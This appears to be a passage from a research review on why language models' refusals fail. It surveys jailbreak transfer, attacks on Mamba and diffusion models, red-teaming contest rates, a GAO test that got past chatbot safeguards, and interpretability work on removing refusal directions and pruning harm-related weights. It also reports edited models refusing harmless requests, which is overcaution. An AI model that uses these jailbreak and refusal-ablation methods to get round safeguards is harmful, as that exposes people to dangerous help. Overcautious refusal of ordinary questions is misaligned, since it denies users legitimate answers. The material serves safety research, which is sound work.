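Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the base model. But the model they call the base had already gone through instruction tuning, so the behaviour may not date from pretraining. The resemblance would also appear if the new training had failed to change some answers, whatever made them unsafe. The selection also lowered scores by about 8% in mathematics and about 11% in general knowledge, a drop that Pathmanathan and Huang play down in their summary.

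### Whether failures shrink or move

Nearly every kind of safety training almost eliminates failures on direct requests, so tests that use such requests no longer distinguish good methods from bad ones. Safety training also reduces failures under attack, but the size of the reduction depends on the model as well as the method, as Nguyen and colleagues' results for Gemma and Llama show.

Some of the failures reappear in another form when the training method changes. A model with filtered pretraining lacks the dangerous knowledge until somebody pastes it into the prompt. Bare refusals protect Deepthought partly by turning away harmless users. *ShallowDefend* also includes a rival defence that gave safe replies to 97.9% of scripted attacks on one set of requests, but to only 52.0% of the attacks written by people.

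Defences often do worse when the tester adapts the attack to them. Most of the figures above come from fixed prompts or scripted conversations, so they are better read as the least an attacker could achieve. A method that halves the failure rate on a fixed test may have halved the model's weaknesses, or it may have removed only those the test covers. Adaptive testing of every trained copy would help to distinguish these cases, but the scripted attacks in *ShallowDefend* do not show which happened. Jin and colleagues used a rewriting attack that adapts to the target, and it produced the highest failure rates in their study.

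With the architecture and pretraining fixed, changing the later training shifted some failure rates by tens of percentage points. The training procedure must therefore be part of the cause, and in that sense the cause is structural but repairable. No study here applied all of these methods to one base model, so their combined effect is unknown. The remaining failures could still come from the pretraining text, gaps in the safety data or the transformer design that all these models share.

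## Do they survive a change of architecture or developer?

Nearly all the models in the training experiments were transformers, so those experiments can't show how much that architecture contributes to refusal failures. Researchers can also test whether a jailbreak that works on one model works on others. If it does, the models may share a weakness, and comparing them could help to identify it.

### Jailbreaks that carry over

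In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten answers to each prompt from every model. An automated judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. A jailbreak's strength against a model is its average score over the ten answers, and it succeeds if at least one answer scores 0.5 or more. Repeated sampling mattered because the scores for nearly one prompt in five spanned the full range from 0 to 1.

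The researchers also measured how similarly two models process text. They gave both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal state at the end of the prompt, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts whose internal states were closest to it in that model. The similarity of the two models is the overlap between their lists:

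similarity = (neighbour links found in both models) / (neighbour links found in either model)

If two models share 50 of their 100 neighbours for a typical prompt, they have 150 different neighbours between them, so the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Two random lists would share only about one neighbour.

The transfer score is the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the target model was stronger against the source model than a prompt that failed on the target. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect prediction. Twenty models make 380 ordered pairs, but Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair of models, leaving 190 scores.

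No pair of very similar models had weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so strong transfer doesn't require similarity. The relationship looked tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models were that large, and three of them were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. The researchers chose the layer for their similarity measure because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is.

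A transfer score can be high even when few jailbreaks work on the target. If only 20 of the 10,329 prompts succeeded on it, but those 20 were the strongest against the source, the score would be 1.

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to increase transfer by making models more alike. For three pairs of models from different families, they trained a "student" model to imitate a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, but never its answers to harmful requests. They mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. When Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong against the student then worked better on the target.

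This is a practical worry for companies with closed models, because an attacker could train a stand-in without sending the company any harmful requests. It is less clear as evidence about causes, because the extra refusals may have made the student harder to break. The jailbreaks that still beat it would then be stronger and work better on any target. Training a student on the same refusals and its own harmless answers would show how much of the increase comes from this effect.

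### Whether the shared flaw is fundamental

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of "a more fundamental flaw" in how models represent text, not only because safety training fails to generalise. The imitation experiment gives this some support, because the student came to share more of the target's weaknesses even though it kept its own refusals and learned nothing about how the target handles harmful requests.

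But the similarity measure uses only harmless prompts, so it can't identify a flaw. Two models may represent text similarly and still fail because their safety examples leave out the same kinds of request. Models from one family often have the same pretraining text and closely related safety training, and different families learned from overlapping web text. One could separate these explanations by giving two copies of a base model very different safety examples. If the same jailbreaks still worked on both, a shared representation would be a more likely cause than a shared gap in the safety examples.

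All 20 models are also transformers that generate text from left to right, as the paper acknowledges. The results therefore can't show whether the flaw belongs to transformers, to language models in general, or to models trained on this kind of text.

### How different the architectures are

Claims that a result holds "across architectures" are often based on models that are much less varied than the phrase suggests. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026), for example, compares four transformers with one model of another design. The table shows what differs between the models in the usual comparisons.

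| Models compared | What differs | What usually stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Gemma and Qwen | Size, details of the layers, developer | Transformer design, left-to-right prediction, much of the web text |
| Ordinary and mixture-of-experts transformers | How the feed-forward part is divided up | Attention, left-to-right prediction, much of the web text |
| Ordinary and diffusion language models | The order in which the model fills in its answer, and the training objective | Transformer design, much of the web text |
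| Transformers and state-space models | Attention, which state-space models replace | Left-to-right prediction, much of the web text |

OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits each layer's feed-forward network into many smaller ones and uses only a few of them for each token. They were among the models that mostly stopped refusing once testers had started a harmful answer for them, so this weakness doesn't depend on having a single feed-forward network in each layer.

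### Models without attention

State-space models such as Mamba differ more from transformers. A transformer can access every earlier token, but a state-space model carries forward a fixed-size summary and updates it with each new token.

Despite this difference, Mamba seems to organise text much as transformers do. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* used a nearest-neighbour comparison like the one in the transfer study, on two sets of test inputs. At the last layer, pairs that included Mamba matched less well than pairs of transformers, averaging 0.230 against 0.388 on the first set and 0.306 against 0.474 on the second. Three-quarters of the way through the layers, the differences were only 0.014 and 0.004. Angell and colleagues measured similarity at nearly that depth, so if similarity makes jailbreaks transfer, they should transfer to Mamba about as well as they do between different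 families of transformer.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) transferred a refusal direction from a transformer to Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model without attention. They gave both models the same harmful and harmless prompts, found the rotation that best aligned the two models' internal states, and used it to map the direction from one to the other. When they removed the transferred direction, Falcon-Mamba answered harmful requests about as often as when they removed its own refusal direction. Removing a random direction had much less effect. The result was weaker for RWKV-6, a recurrent model that also has no attention.

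Some of this agreement was almost inevitable, because a rotation can turn any one direction into any other, and the researchers fitted theirs to prompts that differed mainly in whether they were harmful. In a harder, more convincing test, they left out the most difficult category of prompts and checked how well a harm detector carried over from the transformer could sort it. The detector scored 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.78 for the target model's own detector.

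Falcon-Mamba is also vulnerable to a familiar attack that dictates how the answer should begin. The attack succeeded 98.0% of the time when the model had no extra defence. Falcon-Mamba has no attention, so attention can't be necessary for this failure. Attention could still affect how often such failures occur, but comparing Falcon-Mamba's rate with those of transformers wouldn't show whether it does, because the models also differ in developer and training.

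Isolating the effect of architecture requires models that match in everything else. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) uses such a pair, Mamba-2.8b and the transformer Pythia-2.8b, which are the same size and were trained on the same text. Neither has been fine-tuned, so neither has been trained to refuse requests. Giving both the same safety training and then comparing their failure rates on the same jailbreaks would provide good evidence about the effect of architecture.

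### Models that don't write from left to right

A diffusion language model starts with a blank answer and fills in the positions over many steps, in no fixed order. Most of these models are still transformers, so they provide little evidence about the effect of changing the whole architecture. But their training objective is different, because they learn to restore missing tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one.

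Switching to a diffusion architecture doesn't seem to remove refusal failures or make them much worse. *The Devil behind the mask* (2025) found that diffusion models resisted existing jailbreaks about as well as ordinary models did, but were highly vulnerable to a new attack that exploits how they fill in answers.

In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that these models gave to words typical of refusals and words typical of compliance, before the models had filled in any of the answer. The ratio of refusal to compliance probability was 5 to 11 times higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In 86% to 90% of comparisons, a randomly chosen harmful request had a higher ratio than a randomly chosen harmless one. Under attacks that put the attacker's text into the blank answer, that figure fell to between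 15% and 49%, so the attacked requests tended to look safer than the harmless ones by this measure.

This resembles shallow alignment. In both kinds of model, safety training produces a strong tendency to refuse when the answer is still blank, and an attacker can weaken that tendency by supplying part of the answer. That part has to be the opening in an ordinary model but can be anywhere in a diffusion model. This type of failure therefore doesn't require left-to-right prediction, although left-to-right prediction affects its form.

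The evidence is thin, however. Bach and colleagues studied only four models. One was a mixture of experts, but they tested whether they could detect attacks on it, not whether it was easier to attack. Some diffusion models also start from the weights of an ordinary model, so they may inherit some of its weaknesses.

### A fortyfold range between models

Comparing developers is easier, because dozens of companies now release models and testers can attack them all in the same way. The security company Gray Swan does this in public contests. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the series restarted in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money. Contestants don't know which model they are attacking.

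Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the results of a contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026. About 4,500 people sent 5.7 million messages, each counted as one attempt, and 2.8% succeeded. Only about a quarter of the contestants had any success. Among the 24 models ranked, the success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

No model had an attack success rate of zero, which is consistent with the view that models can't be made fully safe. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 231 messages for a 50% chance of breaking GPT-6.1 Terra, and a program could send that many in an afternoon. If the contestants spread their attempts equally across the models, they broke even this one more than 600 times.

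A nonzero rate doesn't need a structural explanation, though. Each model could have its own unpatched gaps, and a judge that wrongly counted 0.3% of failed attacks as successes would produce a rate of 0.3% for a model that resisted every attack. FAR.AI's judge made this error more often. The contests also collect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, so some of the successes may not be refusal failures.

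An attacker would need only about six messages for an even chance of breaking Nemotron, whose 11.4% rate is nearly forty times the lowest among the 24 models. This range favours the view that developers have left fixable gaps. A flaw that added the same amount to every model's rate could add at most 0.3 percentage points, because the lowest rate is 0.3%. The other 11.1 points of Nemotron's rate would have to come from something that varies between models.

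However, a shared flaw may affect some products less than others because their developers contain it better. The range is strong evidence that developers can reduce successful attacks, but much weaker evidence about why the models fail.

Gray Swan also runs private tests of how often a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model, all released in November 2026 | Chemical | Biological |
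|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |

All three did slightly worse in biology, whereas FAR.AI had found that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted attacks much better in biology than in chemistry. Google may have strengthened its chemical safeguards since then, but the two organisations used different requests and attacks, so the difference may come from the tests.

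### Refusals by the model and blocks by the service

The safety index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 combines five tests. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on the same subjects, with more weight on the refusals. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which avoids many disputes about what a model should refuse.

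The launch article distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the service, which matters because only the open models were certain to run without filters. Testing the models under these conditions is a sensible way to estimate what a determined user could get from each one, since anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters out, but it is a poor way to compare the models themselves.

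Suppose, with invented numbers, that a closed model's service blocks 90 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 6 of the 10 that get through. The product has stopped 96% of the requests. An open model with no filters that refuses 90 of the same 100 would score lower, although it refused 90% of the requests it received and the closed model refused only 60%. The open model isn't necessarily better at refusing, because the 10 requests that got past the filter may have been the hardest to recognise as harmful. To find out, the closed model would have to be tested with its filters off.

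### A government test of four chatbots

All of these comparisons rely on someone deciding correctly which answers are harmful. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was more careful about this than most. In spring 2026 its staff tried to get help with planning attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four produced feasible information that could help someone carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The staff used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the information was viable.

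This is hard to dismiss as a scoring error. The safeguards of all four products also reacted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, and the staff got past them with common techniques. The products evidently detected a problem, so a complete inability to recognise this kind of request can't explain the failures.

GAO's test found a failure in each product, but it can't show which is safest because it gives no failure rates and covered different plans on different products. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that in a test that July, FAR.AI jailbroke two of four flagship models for under $300 each but failed to jailbreak the other two. The two sets of results don't conflict, because FAR.AI was looking for jailbreaks that work on most requests in a domain, whereas GAO needed only one success per product and could keep adjusting its prompts. The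 companies may also have improved their safeguards between the two tests.

### A prompt that no open model refused

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found an even more uniform result in *The Safety Divide*, its test of 17 open models from developers including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba. ADL gave each model ten prompts, ten times each. One prompt concerned an old antisemitic trope about a global conspiracy, and no open model tried to refuse it. That result may not include OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which refused nearly everything and which ADL excluded from most of its results.

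Such agreement between different companies' models could suggest a common structural cause, since this trope is widespread in pretraining text and all of the models were presumably trained on it. But several developers may also have left the same gap in their safety examples by coincidence, concentrating on weapons, crime and open abuse and omitting conspiracy theories that sound like ordinary questions.

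The companies' models are also less independent than they look. The smallest DeepSeek model in the test is a version of Alibaba's Qwen that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own larger model, so a gap it shares with Qwen hardly counts as a second piece of evidence.

Developers may also have wanted their models to answer. A good response to a question about a conspiracy theory might explain where it came from and why it is false. ADL named five prompts that a model should ideally always refuse, and the prompt with the lowest refusal rate, presumably the conspiracy theory prompt, wasn't among them. ADL's comparison of two closed models shows how much policy can affect refusal rates. GPT-4o refused 82% of the time and the newer GPT-5 only 69%, which ADL thinks may be because OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give safe partial answers instead of refusing.

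The scoring is another possible cause. The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases, so a model that firmly rejected the trope without using them would count as not refusing. They detected harmful content with a similar list of words, including "racist" and "discriminate", which are likely to appear in a rebuttal. They added some human review but acknowledge that they may have misclassified some answers.

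Reading the 170 answers to the prompt could narrow this down. If most reject the trope, there is little failure to explain. If most repeat it approvingly, a developer could train a model to handle several such tropes and test it on others, which would help distinguish a coverage gap from mismatched generalisation.

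## What the inside of the models shows

Testing more models from the outside may never show why so many of them fail in the same way. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes, change some of them and see whether its behaviour changes.

### From correlation to intervention

Suppose an internal signal is always strong when a model refuses a request. The signal may help cause the refusal, or it may only accompany it, as a speedometer reading rises with a car's speed without moving the car. To find out, researchers remove or alter the signal and test the model again. If the refusals stop, the signal was necessary for them, at least in that model and on those prompts. If strengthening the signal makes the model refuse harmless requests, it is also enough to trigger a refusal.

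Damaging almost any part of a network can change its behaviour, so careful researchers also remove random components of similar size and check that the model can still do other tasks.

The component can be a pattern in the activations, which the model recomputes for every prompt, or a group of weights, which stay the same across prompts.

### A single refusal direction

The best-known result of this kind concerns activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's internal state over 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the refusal direction r. To remove it from an internal state x, they computed

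x′ = x − (x · r) r

In an invented example where each state has two numbers, the harmful average is (5, 6) and the harmless one is (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). For a state of (4, 7), x · r is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8. Subtracting 8 times r from the state leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which has no component along r.

The researchers calculated candidate directions at several layers and token positions and kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. On 100 new harmful requests, removing this direction stopped most refusals. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In the largest model of each family, removing the direction changed scores on a general knowledge test by at most 1.4 percentage points.

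They also traced how one jailbreak worked in the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. Adding a piece of optimised text to harmful requests weakened the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, whereas random text of the same length did not. The parts of the network that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the added text. This is a plausible mechanism, but the analysis covers only one model and one piece of text.

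Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and say they don't know what the direction means. It might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues later found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. In those cases, the problem is that recognising harm doesn't lead the model to refuse, so developers wouldn't need to teach it to recognise harm.

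### Several directions

Averaging produces one direction by design, so it can't show whether there are others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used an optimisation procedure to search for any direction with the right effects. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of directions that control refusal. A cone consists of every mixture

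λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the b's are directions at right angles to each other. The cones had up to five dimensions, though more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

Directions at right angles aren't necessarily separate mechanisms. When the researchers removed one direction, a second one at right angles to it became weaker in later layers, because the network mixes its numbers as it processes them. They therefore tested whether removing either direction left the other's strength unchanged at every layer, and several directions passed this stricter test. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together produced more harmful answers, and removing four or more produced more than removing the single direction found by averaging.

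An optimiser might find directions that control the model but play no part in its normal operation. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by optimising text that weakened one of the independent directions when added to a prompt. The text jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so an attacker can reach that direction through the prompt alone. They also optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which they note may have kept them from finding more distinct mechanisms.

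The single-direction and cone accounts of refusal may both be right. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests and of requests too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, typical pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for missing information.

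Removing the safety direction gave a different result. The model then rarely refused harmful requests, but it still refused about 30% to 50% of the time in categories such as incomplete requests. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal share a core of internal features and also use features specific to each category. Controlling refusal with one direction therefore doesn't prove that the mechanism is simple, though an attacker may need to target only the shared core.

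### The weights behind harmful answers

Refusal directions help explain how a model declines a request. Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once it no longer declines. Their main experiments used the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

They began with 412 harmful requests and the answers that a jailbroken version of each model gave to them. For every weight W they calculated an importance score:

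score = W × ∂L/∂W, where L = −log P(harmful answer | request)

The gradient ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss L changes as the weight W changes. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus the score. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer about 10% less likely. If the gradient were +0.2, removing the weight would make the harmful answer more likely, so the researchers would keep it.

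Many weights that support harmful answers also support ordinary ones. The researchers therefore scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and protected the weights that mattered most. For Llama, they started with the 0.004% of weights that most favoured harmful answers and spared any that were also among the 0.07% most important for harmless ones. In the end they removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. Most of Llama's top weights for harmful answers were apparently also important for ordinary tasks.

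The score estimates the effect of removing one weight at a time. That estimate may not hold when thousands are removed at once, so the researchers had to test this directly. The table shows average harm scores before and after the removal, on a scale from 0 (harmless or refused) to 1 (fully and specifically harmful).

| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation combined with role-play | 0.24 → under 0.01 | 0.15 → under 0.01 | 0.34 → under 0.01 |
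| Optimised text added to the request | 0.28 → under 0.01 | Ineffective before removal | Ineffective before removal |
| Encoded requests | Model can't decode them | 0.14 → 0.02 | 0.11 → 0.03 |
| 256 invented examples of compliance | 0.43 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.02 | 0.24 → 0.01 |
| Further training on harmless data | 0.30 → 0.04 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.22 → 0.15 |

These attacks have little in common on the surface, but removing the same weights weakened nearly all of them. The main exception is Llama's result with invented examples, where removing the weights brought no improvement when there were 16 examples.

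The strongest attack in the study disabled refusal and also supplied the opening of the answer. Under this attack, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 after the removal, and Qwen 32B still scored 0.46. The altered models could therefore still give some harmful help, although they often produced incoherent text when refusal was disabled.

Removing weights identified from one kind of harmful request also reduced other kinds of harmful output. For example, removing the weights identified from requests for malicious software greatly reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The researchers excluded requests that belonged to both the category used to find the weights and the category used to test them, so overlapping examples alone don't explain this result.

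### Controls and side effects

The score picks out weights that matter for harmful behaviour. Removing random weights, matched to the targeted ones in number, size and location in the network, had almost no effect on harm or general ability. Removing the weights ranked just below the targeted ones reduced harm less than removing the targeted ones did.

The researchers also tested whether their method could remove any ability they chose. When they removed the weights they had identified as producing answers to trivia questions, harmful answers also fell roughly in proportion. Factual knowledge seems more entangled with the rest of the model than the ability to give harmful answers is.

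The models kept most of their general ability, losing the most in following instructions. They also became more cautious, because some of the removed weights normally suppress refusal. On harmless questions about personal finance, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of these questions, but the 14B version opened with an apology 73.0% of the time.

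Orgad and colleagues report that the altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. This is only partly true of Llama, which judged 32% of harmless requests to be harmful after the alteration, up from 2% before. The altered models refused nearly every request to explain a harm, so the researchers tested that ability by supplying the first few words of the explanation.

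The harmful behaviour largely returned when the researchers retrained the altered models on 30 harmful examples. The recovery was incomplete, since some of the restored answers had the form of harmful instructions without the substance. This quick return suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the models, and that the removal had only made it harder to turn into an answer.

The researchers claim only that the removed weights are necessary for harmful answers. A model may need these weights whichever jailbreak got it to start answering, so the weights don't explain why it started.

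The refusal that safety training builds is concentrated in a few layers, while the ability to give harmful answers is much more spread out. Removing refusal weights from five consecutive layers of Llama's 32 disabled refusal about as well as removing them from the whole model. Six of 48 layers were enough in Qwen 14B, and seven of 64 in Qwen 32B. For harmful answers, matching the effect of whole-model removal required removing the targeted weights from half of Llama's layers, and no continuous half was enough in either Qwen model.

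### How safety training creates the separation

The ability to give harmful answers might be separable because of the architecture, the pretraining text or safety training. OLMo 3 helps test these explanations because its developers released versions from every stage of training. Orgad and colleagues removed different numbers of weights from each version of the 7-billion-parameter model. In every test, they supplied the opening of a harmful answer. The table shows how far they could reduce harmful answers while losing at most 10 percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions.

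| Training completed | Harm score before removal | Largest reduction | Harm score before removal, refusal disabled | Largest reduction, refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 0.70 | 47.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Second stage of pretraining | 0.65 | 54.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 0.67 | 77.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Example answers | 0.59 | 82.4% | 0.60 | 38.5% |
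| Preference comparisons | 0.28 | 98.0% | 0.64 | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 99.1% | 0.62 | 95.6% |

In models trained on example answers, removing the weights critical to harmful answers reduced those answers mainly by making the model refuse more. When the researchers disabled refusal, the largest reduction fell from 82.4% to 38.5%. After preference training, the largest reduction was above 94% even with refusal disabled. Orgad and colleagues suggest that safety training first builds the refusal gate and later gathers the critical weights into a small, separable group.

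Other models mostly fit this pattern. With refusal disabled and the same limit on lost accuracy, the largest reduction was 97.0% for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B but 39.7% for a Mistral model trained to follow instructions but not explicitly for safety. Size also mattered, as the researchers could separate harmful answers from general ability well in Qwen models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, but not in one with 1.5 billion.

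The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, however, because each stage of OLMo 3 adds more training and different data as well as a new method. The jump after preference training could come from any of these. Some of the separation also appeared before safety training formally began, during training on long texts, and the researchers noticed the first refusal-like behaviour after pruning at the same point. A strict test would need to control what those texts contained. The test requests came from the same collection as those used to find the weights, so the reductions are probably larger than they would be on unfamiliar requests.

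OLMo 3 has the same basic architecture throughout, so architecture alone can't explain why the separation grows. If Orgad and colleagues are right, the separation is a structural effect of training. But it isn't obviously a cause of refusal failures, since it is clearest in the models with the most safety training.

The result also complicates the idea of shallow alignment. The weights behind harmful answers became easier to isolate even when the test supplied the opening and disabled refusal, which shouldn't happen if training had changed only how answers open. Yet the harm score with refusal disabled hardly changed over the last three stages. Training had reorganised the ability to give harmful answers without noticeably weakening it, so anything that gets past refusal can still elicit them.

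Developers could therefore try to weaken that ability directly instead of only strengthening refusal. Orgad and colleagues don't present their method as a finished defence, and the extra refusals and quick recovery are reasons not to treat it as one.

### Evidence for more than one mechanism

Jailbreaks may not all get past refusal in the same way, even though removing one set of weights weakened many of them. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, found that a model's internal state after reading a prompt can help predict whether a jailbreak will work. Across five open models, their classifiers were right at least 70% of the time on types of jailbreak they had been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. On other types, they often did worse than guessing. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the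 prompt.

The classifiers may instead have learned which types of jailbreak usually work. They would then fail on a new type even if every jailbreak used the same mechanism. Kirch and colleagues also accept that universal features may exist in a form their classifiers couldn't detect. The classifiers transferred best in Ministral 8B, which the researchers describe as having no explicit safety training. Perhaps safety training creates several separate weaknesses, but one model is too little evidence to say.

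The jailbreaks could get past refusal in different ways and still rely on the same weights to produce the answer, so a difference in how they work would be compatible with the results on weights.

Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, found stronger signs of different mechanisms in models deliberately made harmful. All the altered versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 4.5 out of 5 for harmfulness, so their behaviour looked much the same. The versions altered by reinforcement learning stayed closest to the originals internally and still judged harmful requests to be against policy. When the researchers asked the Qwen version to consider safety before answering, its harm score fell from 4.99 to 1.53. The Qwen version trained on harmful example answers had lost much of this judgement, and its score fell only from 4.54 to 4.29.

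The models also responded differently to the same repair. Restoring the original refusal direction largely repaired models from which the researchers had removed it, but only partly repaired those altered by reinforcement learning and didn't help those trained on harmful examples. A developer therefore can't choose a repair from the outward behaviour alone. However, the researchers changed these models' weights deliberately, so the results don't show which of these internal states, if any, an ordinary jailbreak produces.

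Orgad and colleagues have narrowed their claims about a common mechanism. The abstract of an earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, used the weights behind harmful answers to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. In the current version, removing those weights before such training reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, while removing a different set reduced it in every condition. Harmful answers and emergent misalignment therefore seem to depend on largely different weights, and the new title calls the mechanism "shared across harm types" instead of "unified".

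The weights a study identifies also depend on the method used to find them. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make five small models less willing to lie when told to. They used two methods to choose which weights to edit, and at most 4% of all the selected weights appeared in both sets. On average, one method raised the share of honest answers on a test from 63.0% to 84.9%, and the other raised it to 76.6%.

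Orgad and colleagues saw something similar with refusal in Llama. Removing the weights picked by either of two selection methods had much the same effect, although one set was about 2,600 times as large as the other and the two hardly overlapped. So finding one group of weights that a behaviour depends on doesn't rule out others.
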